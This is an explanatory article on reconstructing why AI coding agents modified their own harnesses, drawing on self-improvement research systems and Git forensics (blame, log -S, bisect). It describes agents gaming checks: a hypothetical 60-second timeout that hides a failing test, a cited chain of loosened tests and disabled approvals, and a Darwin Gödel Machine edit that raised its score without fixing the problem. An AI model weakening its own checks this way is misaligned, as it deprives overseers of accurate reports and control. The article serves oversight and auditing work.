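# Recovering why an AI agent changed its own harness from its version history

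## The question an overseer has to answer

An AI agent consists of a language model and the software around it, which engineers call the harness. The model takes in text and puts out text. The harness gives the model its instructions, runs the commands the model outputs, returns the results, keeps notes from one session to the next and blocks actions that the owner has forbidden. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents and also defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The smallest harness it covers has about 100 lines of Python and gives the model a single tool, a command line. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, has 43 tools.

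Agents now edit their own harnesses. An overseer may find a line in an agent's instructions months after the agent added it and need to know why it is there. By then the session that produced the edit is over, and the overseer has only the surviving records.

Harness here means everything around the model that someone can edit without retraining it: prompts, tools, memory files and control code. It excludes the thing the agent works on, such as the program it is repairing. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) draws the same boundary and divides the harness into eight components, including planning, memory, tools, standing instructions, permissions and the checks on the agent's output. Edits to these parts can matter a great deal. The paper cites a benchmark of 50 mobile-app programming tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness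 and 12% in another, though the comparison did not hold computing effort equal.

Part of the harness is ordinary prose. Many projects keep a file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, with instructions for the agent on how to build the program, which tests to run and what to leave alone. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) sampled 1,000 public code repositories that coding agents had contributed to, and found at least one such file in 66.2% of the more popular half and 50.2% of the less popular half. The agent might not follow these instructions. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude treats the files as context, and an owner who wants to guarantee that an action is blocked has to use a setting that the software enforces.

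### How an agent comes to edit its own harness

A coding agent's job is to edit files, and most of its harness is files. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes edits that change the program under development, such as a bug fix, from edits that change the agent, such as a new rule in the instruction file that shapes how it handles later tasks. The two kinds of edit can look alike, and version control systems let an agent make both in one commit.

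The survey describes the agent at round $t$ as

$$\mathcal{A}_t = (\mathcal{S}_t, \mathcal{H}_t, \theta_t)$$

where $\mathcal{S}_t$ stands for memory, skills, tools and context, $\mathcal{H}_t$ for the control structure, and $\theta_t$ for the model's parameters. (The first two together make up the harness in the sense used here.) Working on a task leaves behind a trajectory $\tau_t$, the sequence of actions and what the agent observed after each, and feedback $f_t$, such as test results. An update mechanism $\mathcal{U}$ turns these into a proposal:

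$$\widetilde{\mathcal{A}}_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}_t, \tau_t, f_t)$$

A self-modification is a lasting change to the harness that the agent itself wrote or proposed. A person may decide whether to accept a proposal, the decision may depend on a test score, or the agent may simply save the file. If the proposal is accepted, it becomes $\mathcal{A}_{t+1}$ and guides later work. Otherwise, the agent stays as it was.

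In an invented example, a coding agent maintains a company's software, and its instruction file contains the rule "stop any test run after 60 seconds". The agent added the rule some months ago, and an overseer now has to decide whether to keep it. The limit could be reasonable, since Gertler and his co-authors list a default limit of 120 seconds for shell commands in Claude Code, which users can raise to 600. But 60 seconds is short for a large test suite, so the overseer ought to know what the rule is for.

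### What a version history holds

An overseer would naturally look first at the project's version history. Most teams keep one with Git, a program that records successive states of a set of files. Each recorded change, called a commit, stores the full contents of every file at that moment, a pointer to the previous commit (its parent), the names of the author and the committer with the times, and a free-text message. Git computes the diff, the list of lines added and removed, only when someone asks to see it, by comparing the commit with its parent. For the 60-second rule, the overseer can therefore establish which line appeared, when, and under what name. The message is whatever the agent typed, and Git does not check whether it is accurate.

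Git never changes a commit after creating it, which makes the history look more permanent than it is. A branch is only a name that points to a commit, and it moves forward as new commits are added. When an author amends a commit, Git writes a new one and moves the branch to it. The old commit can still be found through a log on the author's machine, but Git may delete it once that log entry expires. An agent that tried a limit of 300 seconds, changed its mind and amended the commit could leave a shared history with no record of the first attempt.

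Teams that host their code on a service such as GitHub usually also use pull requests, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as proposals to merge changes from one branch into another. Each pull request's page shows the description, the reviewers' comments, the commits, the results of automated checks and the diff. A commit has no field for the description or the comments, so an overseer with only a copy of the repository may not have the discussion in which someone asked about the 60 seconds and got an answer.

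Some self-modifications leave no commit. By default, Claude Code lets the model save notes for itself about build commands, debugging and the user's preferences. It keeps these notes in a folder under the user's home directory, outside the repository. If the agent in the example had written its rule there, the project's Git history would not show it.

### What counts as a reason

Suppose the overseer finds the commit, and its message reads "Limit test runs to 60 seconds". This is a reason of a sort, since it gives the aim of the edit, but it adds almost nothing to what the overseer could learn from the diff. Describing what is missing requires more precise terms than "the reason", and software engineering research has them.

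In *Decomposing the Rationale of Code Commits*, Al Safwan and Servant (2019) interviewed 20 software developers about times they had tried to understand a commit and asked them to break its rationale into parts. They then surveyed 24 more developers about their experience with those parts. They identified 15 components. Three concern the objective of the change (goal, need and benefits). Four concern its design (constraints, alternatives, the grounds for the selected alternative, and dependencies on other changes). Five concern its execution (committer, time, location, modifications, and an explanation of the modifications). The last three concern its evaluation (validation, maturity stage and side effects).

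Six of these matter most when an agent has edited its own harness. The answers below are for the invented example and assume the agent wrote the rule because test runs were hanging.

| Component | Question it answers | Possible answer for the 60-second rule |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What should the change achieve? | The agent no longer waits for a test run that will never end. |
| Need | Why was that necessary? | Test runs hung in three sessions that week. |
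| Constraints | What limited the choice? | The agent could edit its instructions but not the enforced time limit. |
| Alternatives | What else was possible? | Repair the test that hangs, or run it separately. |
| Side effects | What else does the change do? | A sound test that needs more than 60 seconds never finishes. |
| Validation | How did the change achieve the goal? | Later sessions got past the point where earlier ones had stalled. |

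Git automatically records the committer, location, modifications and timestamp of each change. But the time component is the reason a change was made when it was, which a timestamp doesn't show. Somebody has to write down everything else, and developers told Al Safwan and Servant that they seldom do this for alternatives or constraints.

The list's boundaries are uncertain because it combines what all the interviewees proposed, they had seen a draft of nine components before settling their answers, and some objected to parts of it. One wanted validation removed, arguing that it explains why code is correct, not why it exists. That is a fair point for ordinary code, but the two are harder to separate for a self-modification, since a harness edit often stays in place because of a favourable test result.

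Goal and need are the pair most easily confused. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (Sun, Saha and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OkHttp, a widely used Java library for web requests. A developer removed support for a network protocol extension called ALPN, and the commit message stated only that goal. The need appeared in comments in two issue reports, which described a call in Android's encryption library that was unsafe when several threads used it at once and could crash the program. One of the reports also recorded the workarounds that developers had considered. Someone who read only the commit would know what the developer set out to do, but not that the risk of a crash was the reason.

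### Three meanings of "why"

Even with a complete set of components, the question "why" is ambiguous. Al Safwan, Elarnaoty and Servant (2022) point out in a longer study, *Developers' Need for the Rationale of Code Commits*, that developers who ask why code is the way it is may want to know its purpose, what prompted the change, or why its author did it in that manner. These answers usually fit together when the author is human, and a short conversation clears up any confusion, but they can diverge when an agent edits itself.

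An overseer who asks why an edit was made may want the stated reason, meaning the purpose that the agent or a person wrote down, usually in the commit message, the pull request description or comments in the file. A stated reason may be written before or after the edit, and it can be accurate, incomplete or wrong.

The question can also be about what led to the edit. In the survey's notation this is $\tau_t$ and $f_t$, the events the agent encountered and whatever the model computed from them. The harness's running log of tool calls and results can preserve the events, for example, that a test run started at 14:02 and had produced no output by 14:30. No version history contains the model's internal computation, and the model's own description of its thinking is another claim to check. An overseer can realistically hope to recover the events and judge whether they would have given grounds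 for the edit.

An overseer can also ask why the edit is still there. If a selection step compares versions of the harness and keeps the better one, an edit survives because of its measured effect, regardless of what the agent intended. Some systems record that effect. The one in *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) checks each edit's predicted results against the next round of tests, and the one in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) stores the case, the metric and the gain behind each rule it keeps. A measured gain is weaker evidence than it looks, because an edit can undermine the measurement itself. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) found such edits in real runs, and they often persisted in the lineage of the best agent.

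The update formula has no term for a stated reason, so an agent can run the whole loop, from experience to proposal to acceptance, without writing one. An optimiser that saves every version with its score but labels each commit "update" records the effect of each change but not its purpose. OkHttp's commit records a purpose but no events. A team that archives its agent's logs but never compares results before and after an edit will have the events but not the effect.

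Many edits never go through selection. Shanto and colleagues found that 40.4% of the instruction files whose maintenance they analysed had only one recorded modification. A line in such a file may have lasted because it helps, or because nobody has opened the file since. The 60-second rule could easily have lasted for the second reason, in which case its age would not be evidence that it helps.

### Three rival reasons for one line

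Three explanations fit the invented rule about equally well.

One possible explanation is that tests were hanging: a run waited on a database that never responded, and the agent waited for the run until the session ended with nothing produced. If so, the rule is a workaround, and the overseer's next step is to look for the hang. If someone has since fixed it, the rule is no longer needed and can be removed. If not, the overseer might replace the written rule with an enforced time limit, which applies even if the model overlooks the rule.

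The agent may instead have made the rule because compute was costly. In that case, the overseer needs to find out whether anyone permitted the agent to give up test coverage to save money. The person who owns the budget may be happy to keep the rule, perhaps with a longer test run once a night.

The agent may instead have added the rule because a slow test kept failing. A run that stops at 60 seconds never reaches the failure, so the agent can truthfully report that it saw none. In that case, the agent has weakened a check on its own work. The overseer would remove the rule, run the slow test to the end, and re-examine the changes that the team accepted while the rule was in force. The overseer would also search the history for related edits, because such edits can add up to a loss of control that no single one shows in full. Gertler and his co-authors describe a series in which an agent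 first changes a test so that it accepts incomplete output, then gives a new tool write access, then switches off the approval that governed the tool.

The diff is the same one line in all three cases, and only the need behind it differs. "Limit test runs to 60 seconds" would be an honest commit message for any of them. The cases can also overlap, since a test that hangs on Monday may fail on Tuesday, and an agent that met both might mention only the hang. Treating a harmless workaround as suspect means rerunning some tests and spending an afternoon reading, whereas treating a disabled check as a workaround leaves the check disabled. When the records don't show which need it was, I think the overseer should rule out the failing test first, judging by those consequences alone.

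If a person had made the change, the overseer could ask them why. One developer told Al Safwan and Servant that the length of a hard search depends on how responsive the other person is. Another said they would give up if no record existed and the author had left the company. An agent's overseer starts out close to that situation, because each Claude Code session begins with an empty context apart from the instruction files and saved notes that the harness loads. A new session can suggest a reason for the 60-second rule, but unless the notes or logs cover the original events, it has to infer that reason from the same line the overseer is reading.

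The overseer therefore starts from the records and works in a fixed order. The first step is to find the change by tracing a line or a behaviour back to the commit that introduced it. The overseer then reads what anyone wrote about the change in the commit message, the pull request and any linked issues. Next, the overseer tests the stated reason by checking whether test runs really hung before the commit and whether sessions went better after it. The overseer then scores each component separately, so that recovering the goal is not mistaken for recovering the need. Finally, the overseer improves the records so that the next edit is recorded with its evidence.

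## What self-modifying agents record about each change

How much an overseer can recover depends on what the system stored when the agent made the edit. Research systems in which agents edit themselves store far more than an ordinary commit does, because they need performance data on earlier versions to choose which one to build on. Their builders designed these records to guide the search for better agents, and the records are more useful for some of an overseer's questions than for others.

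Several of these systems are named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. One of them, Gödel Agent, works by monkey patching (replacing parts of a program while it runs), according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). A program can be patched this way without changing any file, so a version history can miss the change. The five designs below all save their changes, but they differ in how much they record about the reasons.

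### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests each rewrite instead of requiring proof that it will help, because such proof is impossible in practice. The system starts from one coding agent, whose underlying model never changes. In each of 80 rounds, it picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few working children. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a feature to add, receives that proposal as a task, and edits its own code to carry it out. The system then tests the child on programming problems. On SWE-bench, a set of real issues from open-source Python projects, the success rate rose from 20% for the first agent to 50% for the best one.

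For each change, the system keeps the diff, the proposal, the child's score and a link to its parent. The proposal gives the goal. The parent's logs contain the failures the proposal was based on, so a patient reader could work out at least part of why the change was needed. The agents cannot change how the system maintains the archive or picks parents. It is less clear whether they can change the scoring, because the paper's ethics statement limits self-improvement to "the agent's own Python codebase and evaluation harnesses".

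The archive leaves out any child that fails to compile or can no longer edit code. In the SWE-bench run, only 51.3% of children could still edit code, so nearly half the attempts have no entry, though the full agent logs the team planned to publish may cover some of them. The archive keeps children that work but score badly, so an overseer can't conclude that an edit helped just because it is there. Even the best agent's ancestry includes two children that scored below their parents before later descendants recovered.

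The scores vary in reliability. Every child attempts 10 tasks, those that pass attempt 50 more, and only the strongest go on to 200. A small difference in score between parent and child may be noise.

### Notes that a hyperagent keeps for itself

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the procedure that turns logs into a proposal is fixed. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes it editable. A hyperagent is a single program containing both an agent that does the tasks and an agent that rewrites the program, so it can change how it changes itself. At the start, the rewriting agent receives the location of the code, the earlier results and the number of rounds left, and its job is to modify any part of the code. It does this without the separate step that produced a written proposal in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

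Some hyperagents built their own records anyway. One wrote a performance tracker that saves each generation's score with a timestamp. Another kept a memory file that included explanations. In a run where the task was to predict whether a conference would accept a research paper, the hyperagent noted in this file that generation 66 was accepting 94% of papers and had an accuracy of 52%, down from 61% for generation 64. It attributed this to over-correction in generation 65's changes. An entry three minutes later described the fix, a new prompt that listed explicit grounds for rejection and rejected borderline papers by default, and set a target of 62–64% accuracy.

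That is a better account of an edit than most commit messages give. It includes a need, a goal and a prediction, and an overseer can check the quoted accuracies against the scores the system stored separately. The diagnosis of over-correction is harder to check because the agent inferred it.

The notes are somewhat credible because the agent wrote them for its own use. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues moved hyperagents from such runs to a new task, grading answers to Olympiad mathematics problems. The agents they generated there went from a score of zero to 0.630, which the team attributes partly to the tracking and the memory. An agent that recorded false results would probably improve more slowly. But a wrong explanation attached to a good fix would do the agent little harm, and could stay in the file indefinitely.

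The hyperagent can edit the code that writes its notes, so a later generation can rewrite or drop the notes. The researchers' logs are more dependable for an overseer. They cover all prompts, tool calls, diffs, failures and evaluation results, and in the main experiments the hyperagents could not change how the system scored or selected them.

### Proposals that come with their evidence

*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires a reason before each edit. Its system runs an agent on a set of tasks and groups failures together only if they match on all three of these points: what the automatic checker finally rejected, whether and how the agent's behaviour contributed, and what general kind of behaviour it was. The agent's own model then proposes several different edits. Each comes with an audit record that names the failure pattern, the part of the harness the edit changes,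 the expected effect on behaviour, and what the edit might break.

A separate evaluation decides whether to accept the edit. It uses the tasks that supplied the failures and a second set that the proposing model never sees. If $\Delta_{\text{in}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{ho}}$ are the changes in the number of passes on the two sets, the system accepts an edit when

$$\Delta_{\text{in}} \ge 0, \quad \Delta_{\text{ho}} \ge 0, \quad \max(\Delta_{\text{in}}, \Delta_{\text{ho}}) > 0$$

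For each proposed edit, including those it rejects, the system logs the results, the number of repeats, a summary of the proposal and the decision. The acceptance rule is strict about losses but allows small gains. With two attempts per task, one extra pass can be enough for an edit to be accepted, so an overseer should check the size of the gain as well as the decision. When several edits pass in the same round, the system merges them but records the gain each achieved alone.

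One of the accepted edits resembles the invented 60-second rule. For MiniMax M2.5, the system switched on a limit of 50 tool messages, after which the harness tells the agent to stop repeating itself, take the smallest remaining step and run one check. The failure pattern behind the edit shows that the limit was needed because agents got stuck in unproductive loops of tool calls. From the diff alone, it could have been a way to save money. The audit record has no field for why the limit is 50 and not 80, so someone who wanted to raise it would have to rerun the evaluation.

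*ModularRSI* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) collects more detailed evidence about whether a change is needed. It splits the harness into five modules, such as tool use and the detection of finished tasks, and improves each one separately. The agent attempts every task three times with the same harness. If some attempts succeed and others fail, the agent compares them and records a structured finding of where they diverged, whether a change to the module would plausibly have altered the outcome, and what that change would be. In one example, the successful attempt ran build and packaging commands, while the failed one ran no checks and kept declaring itself finished. The agent proposed that the harness accept this declaration only after a successful build, test or run.

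The system then groups similar findings, gives each candidate change one vote for every distinct task that supports it, and prioritizes the ten highest-ranked changes. An overseer can use the vote count to tell a recurring problem from a single bad session. The system also keeps a revision history for each function, listing earlier code changes and what each one added. This history gets harder to follow when the system merges two overlapping functions, because the result inherits code from both.

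The agent also records reasons not to make an edit. In one case, a failed attempt had produced a program that worked as well as the successful attempt's, so the agent attributed the failure to the checker and did not change the harness. The agent can also record a fault in the module that it can't repair within the module's current design. These systems rarely record such constraints.

The system could not always compare failed attempts with successful ones. Across five runs, 40.67% of task groups had both a success and a failure among the current attempts, and the system could pair another 8.33% with an earlier success. In 14.56% of groups, every attempt had failed and there was no earlier success, so any diagnosis was based on failures alone.

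ModularRSI records much less about whether an individual change worked. A change has to pass static checks, a review of the diff, and a trial on two tasks that looks for crashes and breaches of protocol, but it doesn't have to raise a score. The agent that wrote the change also reviews it, without seeing the task scores, and has to give a one-sentence reason for its verdict. Wu and colleagues report results for whole modules and for the combined harness, which raised accuracy on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, from 47.57% to 52.43%. An overseer who wanted to know what one function contributed would have to measure it.

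### A promotion record outside the agent's reach

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* describes a system in which the agent and the software that runs it each write part of the record. When an agent's scores stall or drop during a task, the software posts a notice. The agent can then inspect the session and write itself a rule with a rationale. The rule takes effect provisionally while the software tests it. If the rule passes, the software promotes it and records the case, the metric and the improvement that justified the promotion.

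The agent has no tool for editing the evaluator, the acceptance test, the stored cases or the promotion record. It can still write a misleading rationale for a change, but it can't make up the gain. This protection assumes the agent isn't trying to get around it, and the paper makes no claim about agents that are.

The strongest form of the test replays up to three earlier failures and up to two cases that contain behaviour worth protecting. The rule has to improve its target metric by at least 0.05 on one of the failures without lowering any metric by that much on any replayed case. This also checks for side effects, though only in a handful of cases. When replay isn't possible, the software watches the next three sessions and promotes the rule if the problem stops or becomes rarer, which is much weaker evidence. Across all 16 runs, agents proposed 2,306 rules and the software retired 1,062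 of them. In the four runs on Terminal-Bench, where replay was impossible, it promoted all 70 proposals. An overseer reading a promotion record therefore has to check which test the rule passed.

An agent can also write a rule to fix a problem that never existed. During development, the models that scored the agent's work penalised it for using the harness's own diagnostic tools, and 14% of the explanations that the team sampled cited those calls as a fault. New instructions to the scoring models reduced this to 0.17%. If the agent wrote a rule in response to such a score, its stated reason could be honest but mistaken.

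### The designs side by side

The last column uses the same six components of rationale as the earlier table for the 60-second rule. The last row describes an agent that edits its instruction file in an ordinary commit.

| Design | What it leaves per change | Who writes it | Can the agent alter it? | Are rejected proposals kept? | Components it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Proposal, diff, parent, score | Agent: proposal. Search program: the rest | Not the archive's upkeep | Weak children stay, broken ones go | Goal, part of the need, validation |
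| Hyperagents | Diff, parent, score, logs, sometimes notes | Search program: scores and logs. Agent: notes | Notes yes; scoring no, in the main experiments | Logs include failures | Validation; goal and need if the agent kept notes |
| Self-Harness | Failure pattern, edited part, expected effect, risks, results, decision | Agent: audit record. Evaluation system: results and decision | Not the results or the decision | Yes | Goal, need, expected side effects, validation; rival edits show some alternatives |
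| ModularRSI | Findings, votes, revision history, review verdict | Agent: findings and verdict. Framework: votes and history | It writes the findings, but may edit only the target module's code | Findings include decisions not to edit; diffs allow rollback | Goal, need, some constraints |
| Self-Healing Harness | Rule and rationale; case, metric and gain | Agent: rule and rationale. Runtime software: promotion record | Not the promotion record | Yes, as retired rules | Goal, need, validation, a few side effects |
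| Ordinary commit | Diff, name, time, message | Agent: message. Git: the rest | Yes, by amending the commit | No | Whatever the message happens to include |

Constraints and alternatives are the least well-recorded columns, as they were for the human developers whom Al Safwan and Servant interviewed. Several of these systems try out rival edits, so an overseer can see what else the agent attempted, but none requires the agent to list the options it rejected without coding them. The agent in *Agentic Harness Engineering* must give more of its reasoning in advance, in a change manifest it files with each edit.

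### Why a score cannot supply a reason

A record of selection shows that one version of the harness scored higher than another, or at least well enough to keep. It can't replace a record of reasons, which shows what the edit was for and what prompted it. The agent made the edit before the score existed, so the score can't have been its reason.

The diff and the scores can't distinguish between two reasons that would have led an agent to make the same edit, however many times someone repeats the test. Let $h$ be the harness before the edit and $h'$ the harness after it. A selection step compares the scores $s(h)$ and $s(h')$, and each depends only on the harness, the model and the tasks. If the agent would have written the same line for reason $r_1$ or for reason $r_2$, then $h'$ is identical in both cases, and so is everything that selection can measure.

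If a selection loop had tested the 60-second rule by counting sessions that end without a reported test failure, the count would go up whether the rule stopped runs that hang or cut off a slow test before it could fail. An overseer would keep the rule in the first case and remove it in the second, but could not tell from the count which had happened.

Changes made for the same reason can also score very differently. The Darwin Gödel Machine tried several times to give its agents finer control over file edits, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that performance varied greatly with the implementation. A low score for one attempt therefore doesn't show that the goal was poor.

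Scores can also rise for reasons mostly unrelated to what the benchmark is supposed to measure. On the paper-review task, the best hyperagents went from 0.0 to 0.710. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the early improvement came from learning the right one. Someone with only the score history would probably credit the whole increase to better judgement about papers.

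The Darwin Gödel Machine also produced a modification that gamed its check by raising the score without fixing the problem the check was supposed to detect. The researchers could trace what the modification had done because the archived lineage held the code changes alongside the evaluations. The scores alone would have made the modification look like a success. The lineage did not flag the problem, but anyone who suspected one could inspect the code changes.

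A detailed selection record can still provide evidence for or against a stated reason. If an agent says it added the 60-second rule because tests were hanging, but the only sessions that improved had no hanging tests, the explanation is doubtful. Checking this requires results for each case, which the Self-Healing Harness stores, because an average over the whole benchmark wouldn't show which sessions improved.

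A good reason for a change is also no substitute for measuring its effect. The Self-Healing Harness rejected 383 rules after replay, and 211 of them had fixed the failure that prompted them but damaged something that used to work. The agent may well have had a sound reason for each of those 211 rules. Approving rules one at a time also has limits. In one run, the agent went from slightly better than an unmodified one to slightly worse as the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. Every rule had passed its own test, and no single promotion record explains the decline.

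### What an ordinary deployment leaves

Everyday use lacks most of what makes these records possible. A research loop can repeat its tasks, judges each attempt automatically, and accepts or rejects each change at a definite point, while a separate program runs the agent and stores the results. A coding agent maintaining a company's software works on each task once. If it decides that test runs should stop after 60 seconds, it adds a line to the instruction file, perhaps in the same commit as a bug fix, and writes the commit message itself. There may be no score to compare, and the commit won't show whether the agent first considered fixing the test that hangs.

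The Self-Healing Harness comes closest to this situation, since it works during a session and its agent writes rules when problems occur. But the experiments used benchmark tasks, and the oversight added more expense and delay than many teams would find justified for a one-line change to a text file. Total spending was 1.72 times that of the unmodified agent, and tasks took roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long, mostly because the agent had to wait for its scores.

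The written part of these records is much easier to produce. Self-Harness asks for four things, all of which an agent can supply without a benchmark: the failure it saw, the part of the harness it changed, the effect it expects and what might break. For the 60-second rule, the agent might write a few sentences naming the three sessions that hung and warning that slow tests will no longer finish. Without a separate evaluation, the overseer would have to check those sentences against other evidence, but would at least have a specific claim to check.

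In ordinary projects, people can leave better evidence than any of these loops. A reviewer may have asked about the time limit, or a colleague may have reported the hanging tests in an issue a week earlier. But neither helps an overseer who can't tell which commit introduced the rule, and it's hard to tell from a bug-fix title that a commit also changed the agent.

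## Finding the commit behind a harness behaviour

Suppose the overseer has noticed only that the agent gives up on every test run after a minute. Reading commit titles is a poor way to find out when that began. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Paixão, Tavares et al., 2026) cites a finding by Tafreshipour and colleagues that only 21.9% of commits that change a prompt mention the change. Searching the contents of commits works better. If the overseer can find the words that cause the behaviour, Git can usually trace them to a commit in seconds. Otherwise, the overseer has to run old versions of the harness to see which ones behave the same way.

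### Finding the text the agent reads

The first search covers the current version of every file that Git tracks. (The outputs for the 60-second example are invented and shortened.)

```
$ git grep -n "60 seconds"
AGENTS.md:41:- Stop any test run after 60 seconds.
```

A match doesn't prove that the agent reads the file. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) checked 22,854 popular GitHub repositories in October 2026 and found 2,388 with both an AGENTS.md and a CLAUDE.md. In 1,540 of these, CLAUDE.md redirects to AGENTS.md through a link, an import or a short pointer. In 182, AGENTS.md redirects to CLAUDE.md, and in 598, each file has its own content. The overseer should open both files and follow every import, because the agent may read a rule only through another file.

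A line can also be older than the behaviour it causes. Claude Code began reading AGENTS.md with a release on 18 September 2026, but only in projects without a CLAUDE.md. A rule that someone wrote for a different agent in the spring could therefore have started to affect Claude Code that week without any commit to the project.

If `git grep` finds nothing, the words may come from the harness software itself. Paixão and colleagues ran 1,886 releases of five coding agents, each in a fresh container and connected to a local server instead of the model provider, and saved the first request each release sent. In the latest Claude Code release, tool descriptions made up 77.4% of the request. An overseer can capture a request the same way with the project's own files in place, then search it for the rule. The capture contains the text the model received at the start, whichever file it came from,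 but not instructions that the harness loads later in a session.

### Tracing a known line

For a line in a tracked file, most programmers would try `git blame`, which reports the last commit to change each line:

```
$ git blame -L 41,41 -- AGENTS.md
c41d9e2a (build-agent 2026-09-22 10:15:08 +0000 41) - Stop any test run after 60 seconds.
```

This commit, titled "Use AGENTS.md for agent instructions", moved the text out of CLAUDE.md and left a one-line pointer behind, so it shows where the rule is but not why it exists. Git follows a line automatically when someone renames a whole file, but it detects no rename here because CLAUDE.md still exists. Zarzycki found 396 repositories that had turned CLAUDE.md into a pointer like this, and 337 of those files had previously held their own content.

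Two options help blame trace lines back past the move. With `-w`, blame ignores changes in spacing. With `-C`, according to Git's *blame options*, it also looks for lines that came from other files changed in the same commit. A single `-C` suits about two thirds of the conversions Zarzycki found, which happened in the commit that created AGENTS.md. For the rest, the overseer may have to give `-C` twice, to also search all other files in the commit that created the present one, or three times, to extend the search to any commit.

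Short rules need one more adjustment. By default, `-C` ignores a match with fewer than 40 letters and digits, and the 60-second rule has 28. The overseer has to lower the threshold:

```
$ git blame -w -C10 -L 41,41 -- AGENTS.md
5d20a8c7 CLAUDE.md (lint-bot 2026-07-30 02:00:41 +0000 41) - Stop any test run after 60 seconds.
```

Blame has now reached a formatting commit that replaced the asterisk in front of each rule with a hyphen. That isn't a change in spacing, so `-w` doesn't help, but the overseer can tell Git to disregard the commit:

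```
$ git blame -w -C10 --ignore-rev 5d20a8c7 -L 41,41 -- AGENTS.md
9b7e3f1d CLAUDE.md (build-agent 2026-06-11 15:20:33 +0000 41) - Stop any test run after 60 seconds.
```

Searching for the phrase gets there in one step. `git log -S` lists the commits that changed how often a string occurs in a file, with the newest first:

```
$ git log --oneline -S"after 60 seconds"
c41d9e2 Use AGENTS.md for agent instructions
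9b7e3f1 Fix retry in payment client (#218)
```

The formatting commit doesn't appear because it didn't change the phrase. Restricting this search to AGENTS.md would hide everything before the move. Adding `--all` includes other branches. A short, distinctive phrase works best, because the search can't trace the phrase back past a commit that reworded it or split it across lines. If the wording has changed, `git log -G` with a pattern such as `"test run.*seconds"` lists every commit that added or removed a matching line.

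The third command, `git log -L`, shows each successive version of a passage. It also stops at the move, so the overseer runs it on the old file, starting from the commit before:

```
$ git log --oneline -L '/after 60 seconds/,+1:CLAUDE.md' c41d9e2^
5d20a8c Format Markdown files
-* Stop any test run after 60 seconds.
+- Stop any test run after 60 seconds.
9b7e3f1 Fix retry in payment client (#218)
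+* Stop any test run after 60 seconds.
```

This is the command to choose when the edits themselves matter, for example to see whether the limit was once 300 seconds.

Instruction files mostly change in a way that suits these searches, because a rule is often introduced in a small addition and keeps its wording afterwards. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,303 such files and classified 100 later commits to them by hand. Of these commits, 66 added instructions, 32 altered existing ones and 19 removed some, with some commits doing more than one. The median commit to a Claude Code file added 57 words.

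The searches reveal little about a file that has only one commit, because every line has the same origin. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (Mohsenimofidi, Galster and colleagues, 2026) found that half of 155 AGENTS.md files had never changed. In Zarzycki's larger and later census, the figure was 18.2% of instruction sets. The samples differ, and the later files may have had more time to change. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) counted 24 files with a single commit, all in projects that kept committing afterwards, so project inactivity does not fully explain why files go unchanged.

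A line that was in the file's first commit may also have come from outside the project. Zarzycki found signs of an automatic generator in 15.8% of instruction sets, and 3.4% shared a paragraph word for word with files belonging to at least two other owners. The overseer could check whether the line comes from a template before looking for a reason within the project.

### Bisecting a behaviour

Searching for text fails if the harness builds the sentence from a template and a number in a settings file, or if the limit is in program code. The overseer can then use `git bisect`, which does a binary search through the project's history. The overseer gives it a recent commit that shows the behaviour and an older one that doesn't. Git checks out a commit about halfway between them for the overseer to test. Each test rules out about half the remaining commits, so searching seven hundred commits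 takes about ten tests.

A script can do the testing. Under Git's rules, exit code 0 means the commit is good, and 1 to 127 means it is bad, except for 125, which tells Git to skip a commit that can't be tested. "Bad" here just means that the behaviour is present. This script checks the captured request:

```
#!/bin/sh
../capture-request > ../request.json || exit 125
if grep -q "60 seconds" ../request.json; then exit 1; else exit 0; fi
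```

`capture-request` is a placeholder for the overseer's own tool, which starts the agent against a local server. Both scripts are outside the repository because Git replaces the repository's files at every step.

```
$ git bisect start HEAD 4f02c6d
$ git bisect run ../check-request.sh
9b7e3f1d is the first bad commit
```

Testing the request takes little compute and gives nearly the same answer every time, but it only works if the behaviour comes from words the overseer can recognise in the request. Otherwise, the overseer has to run the agent, perhaps on a toy project with a test that takes 90 seconds, and check whether the agent lets that test finish. The result is noisy because language models can give different results from identical inputs, even with a fixed random seed (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026, *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*).

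Bisection handles noise badly, because a single wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half and Git will still report a first bad commit. If each test is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others, a search of $k$ tests is right throughout with probability

$$(1-e)^k$$

With ten tests and an error rate of 10%, the chance of a correct search is only 35%. Running the agent five times at each commit and taking the majority result reduces the error per commit to about 0.9% and raises the chance of a correct search to about 92%, but it takes 50 runs. Whatever number of runs the overseer can do, it's worth saving some to test the reported commit and its parent repeatedly, because if the two behave alike, the search went wrong.

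Before starting, the overseer should also test the old commit with the model the agent uses today. If the agent already stops at 60 seconds on that commit, either the commit isn't old enough or the cause isn't in the repository.

Bisection also assumes that the behaviour began once and stayed, which may not hold for harness changes. Paixão and colleagues found that Claude Code 2.1.69 replaced 18 tool definitions with a single search tool, and the next release restored them a day later. In a history like that, bisection finds one of the changes, but not necessarily the first.

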